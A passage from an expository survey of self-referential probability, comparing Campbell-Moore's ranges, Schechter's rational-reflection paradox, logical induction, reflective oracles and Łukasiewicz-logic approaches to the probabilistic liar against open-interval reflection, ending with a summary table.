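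Campbell-Moore's theory can also satisfy a version of the Gaifman condition, which every reflective distribution violates. The condition requires the probability that some whole number has a property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. A reflective ℙ assigns probability 1 to the claim that the liar with threshold 1 has probability below 1, and so to the claim that this probability is at most 1 − 1/n for some n. But it assigns probability 0 to the claim for each actual n, so the limit is 0 and the condition fails. Campbell-Moore's worlds contain only the ordinary whole numbers, so if the measures over them are countably additive, both ends of every range satisfy a matching version of the condition.

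The ranges can fail to reflect logic, but only for sentences that the procedure leaves unsettled. The lower end of the range for "G or not G" is 0, although that sentence is a logical truth, and the upper end for "G and not G" is 1, although that sentence is a contradiction. The procedure does settle "0 = 0 or G", which has probability exactly 1.

### Schechter's paradox and the principle of rational reflection

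One could also deny that rational credences have to match what one believes about them. Philosophers have debated this demand under the name "rational reflection". The usual version requires one's credence in A, conditional on the ideally rational credence in A being r, to be r.

Schechter notes that many people already reject this principle, including Christensen, Elga and Williamson. Elga rejects it because learning what one's rational credence was can itself be evidence about A. One should first move to credence r, then update on the information that r was the rational credence, and this update may move one's credence away from r.

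Schechter's paradox uses only the case r = 0, which avoids Elga's objection because updating on something with positive credence can't raise a credence of 0. In unconditional form, this weak principle is

Cr(A and Cr(A) = 0) = 0.

One principle forbids giving any positive credence to "A, but the rational credence in A is 0". Some proposed replacements for full rational reflection still imply this principle, including one of Elga's, at least if there are only countably many candidates for the rational credence function.

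Let L be a sentence provably equivalent to "Cr(L) = 0".

1. By the weak principle, Cr(L and Cr(L) = 0) = 0.
2. "Cr(L) = 0" is equivalent to L, so Cr(L and L) = 0, and therefore Cr(L) = 0.
3. But "Cr(L) = 0" is equivalent to L, so we have proved L.
4. A sentence that we have proved should not have credence 0, so Cr(L) is not 0, which contradicts step 2.

The argument applies even in many non-classical logics designed to avoid the ordinary liar paradox, because it doesn't reason by cases or assume that every sentence is true or false.

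Schechter considers five ways out and finds a serious cost in each:

- We can reject the weak principle. L can then have any credence above 0, in which case L is false. But we would have to allow positive credence in sentences like "it is raining, but the rational credence in rain is 0", and Schechter thinks this amounts to giving up the search for an acceptable reflection principle.
- We can accept that L both has and lacks credence 0, and adopt a logic that tolerates contradictions. This does not help with a companion paradox, which uses a similar principle to prove that every sentence should have credence 1.
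- We can restrict the principle to sentences that have rational credences, and deny that L has one. Some apparently meaningful sentences then have no rational credence.
- We can reject one of the rules linking credence with proof, for instance by adopting a hierarchy of credence functions.
- We can deny that "L and L" is equivalent to L, which is hard to believe.

Every reflective distribution ℙ satisfies the weak principle. If ℙ(φ) is positive, ℙ assigns probability 1 to "P('φ') > 0", so "φ and P('φ') = 0" has probability 0. If ℙ(φ) is 0, the conjunction has probability 0 because it implies φ. L is the sentence called Z earlier, and ℙ(L) = 0, as step 2 requires.

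For a reflective distribution, the argument fails at step 4, because ℙ need not give positive probability to what we prove about it from outside. Schechter answers a similar worry by saying that the argument requires only positive credence in the relevant instance of the weak principle. But if T's axioms give equivalent sentences the same value of P, the instance for L, stated with the symbol P, is equivalent to L and so has probability 0. Open-interval reflection is therefore a version of the fourth response, with the drawback that ℙ can give probability 0 to a true statement about itself.

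### Logical induction: a liar for each day

The theories so far describe a distribution that does not change. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, study a computable process that revises its probabilities every day. ℙₙ(φ) is the probability of φ on day n, and a sentence about the process has to mention the day. The liar becomes a sequence of sentences χ₁, χ₂, χ₃, …, where T proves

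χₙ if and only if ℙₙ('χₙ') < p.

On day n, χₙ poses the same self-reference problem as before, but afterwards it is an ordinary question about a past calculation. Anyone can compute ℙₙ(χₙ) and check whether it was below p, so T either proves or refutes χₙ. On later days, the probability of χₙ tends to 1 if T proves it and to 0 if T refutes it.

The process treats probabilities as prices. A share in φ pays 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and ℙₙ(φ) is the price at which anyone can buy or sell the share on day n. Meanwhile, a theorem prover works through the consequences of T. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices against which no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account, explains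 that the price of every sentence converges and that the limits form a coherent distribution.

The introspection theorem concerns any efficiently computable sequence of sentences φₙ, with interval endpoints aₙ and bₙ that an efficient program can work out from the prices. For every efficiently computable sequence of positive margins δₙ that shrinks to 0, there are positive errors εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that for every n:

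1. If ℙₙ(φₙ) lies in (aₙ + δₙ, bₙ − δₙ), then ℙₙ('aₙ < ℙₙ('φₙ') < bₙ') > 1 − εₙ.
2. If ℙₙ(φₙ) lies outside (aₙ − δₙ, bₙ + δₙ), then ℙₙ('aₙ < ℙₙ('φₙ') < bₙ') < εₙ.

Suppose the interval is (0.6, 0.8) and the margin that day is 0.01. If the price of φₙ is between 0.61 and 0.79, the process assigns a probability near 1 to the price being in the interval. If the price is 0.59 or less, or 0.81 or more, it assigns this a probability near 0. The theorem guarantees nothing for prices within 0.01 of an endpoint. Open-interval reflection had the same kind of exception, but only at the endpoints themselves.

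### Why the price settles at the threshold

A second theorem states that for every rational p strictly between 0 and 1,

ℙₙ(χₙ) → p as n → ∞.

The price of χₙ must end up within 0.01 of p, because otherwise a trader could make unlimited profits with limited risk. If the price is below p, χₙ is true, so each share pays 1 dollar. A trader who buys whenever the price is at most p − 0.01 therefore makes at least 1 − p on each share, and the profits would be unlimited if this happened on infinitely many days. The trader can limit the risk by waiting for the theorem prover to settle each purchase before making the next. If the price is above p, χₙ is false, so a trader who sells at p + 0.01 or more makes at least p on each share. The same argument works for any smaller margin.

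A trader who bought at every price below p and sold at every price at or above p would win whatever the price was. The theory excludes such traders by requiring the amount traded to depend continuously on the prices. A continuous strategy that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must trade nothing at some price in between, and the process can set the price there. Open-interval reflection filled the same jump over the diagonal by allowing a whole range of probabilities at the threshold, whereas here continuity prevents any trader's strategy from having a jump.

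The construction uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the version of Kakutani's theorem for continuous functions with a single output. Given a trader's strategy for the day, an adjustment function raises the price of each share by the amount the trader would buy, or lowers it by the amount the trader would sell, keeping all prices between 0 and 1. This function is continuous in the prices, so it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader can buy only shares that already cost 1 dollar and sell only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit. A program may be unable to compute an exact fixed point, but it can search for rational prices that limit the trader's gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars. Over all days, these gains sum to at most 1 dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to a single trader that combines all the efficiently computable ones.

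The introspection theorem gives a sharper result about the liar. From some day on, the price of χₙ on day n is within 2⁻ⁿ of p. If the price were below p by more than 2⁻ⁿ on infinitely many days, the process would assign a probability close to 1 on those days to the claim that the price is below p. That claim is equivalent to χₙ, so the price of χₙ would also be close to 1, which contradicts its being below p. The same reasoning rules out prices above p by more than 2⁻ⁿ on infinitely many days. The result also holds with any other efficiently computable margin in place of 2⁻ⁿ.

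A logical inductor reproduces the open-interval pattern with ordinary numbers. A reflective distribution assigns probability 0.8 to the liar sentence with threshold 0.8 by giving weight 0.8 to models in which P('G') is infinitesimally below 0.8. In a logical inductor, the difference between ℙₙ(χₙ) and 0.8 is an ordinary number, but it shrinks too quickly for an efficient trader to predict its sign. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the price as looking 80% likely to be below the threshold and 20% likely to be above it. The proportion of true sentences among χ₁, …, χₙ also keeps returning close to 0.8 as n grows.

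They compare this to a friend with a high-precision brain scanner asking how likely you think this claim is to be true: "At 10 am tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." Your probability should fall if you grow confident that the claim is true, and rise if you grow confident that it is false. By 10 am, it should be so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show a probability below 80%.

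### Self-trust and the limit

A logical inductor also satisfies a form of reflection for expectations. On day n, the expected value of ℙₙ('φₙ') is approximately ℙₙ(φₙ), with an error that shrinks to 0 as n grows. Today's probability for a sentence also approximately equals today's expected value of the probability the inductor will assign to it on a later day.

A process that trusts its future probabilities would ideally give φ a probability of at least p today, conditional on its later probability being above p. This fails for a liar sentence about a later day's probability, as van Fraassen's principle did. If φₙ is equivalent to "my later probability for φₙ is below 0.5", it is certainly false conditional on that probability being 0.5 or more. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace the sharp condition with a weight that rises continuously from 0 to 1 as the later probability passes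 p. The process assigns φₙ a probability close to 0 given that its later probability is exactly 0.5, but roughly 0.5 given only that the later probability is extremely close to 0.5.

This self-knowledge does not carry over to the limiting distribution ℙ∞. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that ℙ∞ gives probability 1 only to sentences that T proves. If ℙ∞ also satisfied open-interval reflection for a formula that defines ℙ∞, T would prove every open-interval fact about ℙ∞, and a program could find any of its probabilities to within 0.1 by searching through proofs. An earlier argument showed that no program can do this for a coherent distribution that is certain of T. A reflective distribution must therefore be certain of many things that T does not prove.

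Logical induction has other drawbacks. Its probabilities are exactly coherent only in the limit, and the theorems give little information about how quickly they approach coherence. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical.

### Random answers and continuous truth values

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed reflective oracles, the oracles described earlier that may answer at random when a program's probability equals the number in the question. Suppose the program that contradicts the oracle's answer asks about 0.3 instead of 1/2. It must then output 1 with probability exactly 0.3, so the oracle answers "no" 30% of the time. The correct answer is "no", so the oracle is wrong the other 70% of the time.

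A program can still find its own probability to any precision by repeatedly halving an interval, each time asking whether the probability is above the midpoint. If it is exactly the midpoint, either answer leaves it at an endpoint of the remaining interval, so the search still works.

A program may even find its exact probability by luck. The oracle makes a fresh random choice each time, so if the program above asks its question twice, the answers differ with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Two different answers prove that the program's probability is exactly 0.3, since the oracle would otherwise give the same answer every time. But any fixed number of answers might all agree, so this method isn't guaranteed to work. Oracles also answer questions only about the outputs of programs, which are a small part of what L' can express.

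*Infinitesimally False*, a forum post about truth, relies on continuity, as logical induction does. It uses Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1 and "not A" has the value 1 minus that of A, so "this sentence is not true" has the value 1/2. By Brouwer's theorem, any finite set of self-referential sentences has consistent values, but in 1994 Greg Restall found an infinite family that does not. Its main sentence has no possible real value, because a value of 1 would force it to be 0, and any lower value would force it to be 1. The post gives this sentence a value infinitesimally below 1 and lets "all" and "some" range over a "hyperfinite" number of cases, which is infinitely large but behaves like a finite number. This answers Restall's argument, but the post leaves open whether each such theory can express its own truth predicate or only those of smaller theories. In the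 comments, one of its authors concedes that the logic can handle only continuous truth functions. It therefore cannot express that a sentence has truth value exactly 0, because that test would be discontinuous, although it can express tests that come arbitrarily close.

The table compares these responses with open-interval reflection. "The liar" has threshold p unless the table says otherwise.

| What is dropped | Value given to the liar | Main cost |
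|---|---|---|
| The diagonal lemma (hierarchies and operators) | None, since the language cannot express it | No general statements about the probabilities of all sentences |
| Coherence (Caie) | For threshold 1/2, at least 1/2, with more than 1/2 for its negation, if equivalent sentences keep equal credence | Credences no longer obey the rules of probability |
| A single value (Campbell-Moore) | For threshold 1/2, the range from 0 to 1 | The range for "G or not G" starts at 0 |
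| Weak rational reflection (an option in Schechter) | Any credence above 0, for "my rational credence is 0" | Positive credence in "A, but the rational credence in A is 0" |
| A distribution that never changes (Garrabrant and colleagues) | Tends to p for the liar about day n on day n, then to 0 or 1 on later days | Guarantees hold only in the long run, and the limit does not know itself |
| A fixed answer at the threshold (reflective oracles) | The liar program outputs 1 with probability p | Some answers are wrong at random, and all concern programs |
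| Discontinuous truth functions (*Infinitesimally False*) | 1/2, for "this sentence is not true" | No test for a truth value of exactly 0 |
| Exact self-knowledge (open-interval reflection) | p | Certainty of some false strict inequalities, and probability 0 for the general principle R |
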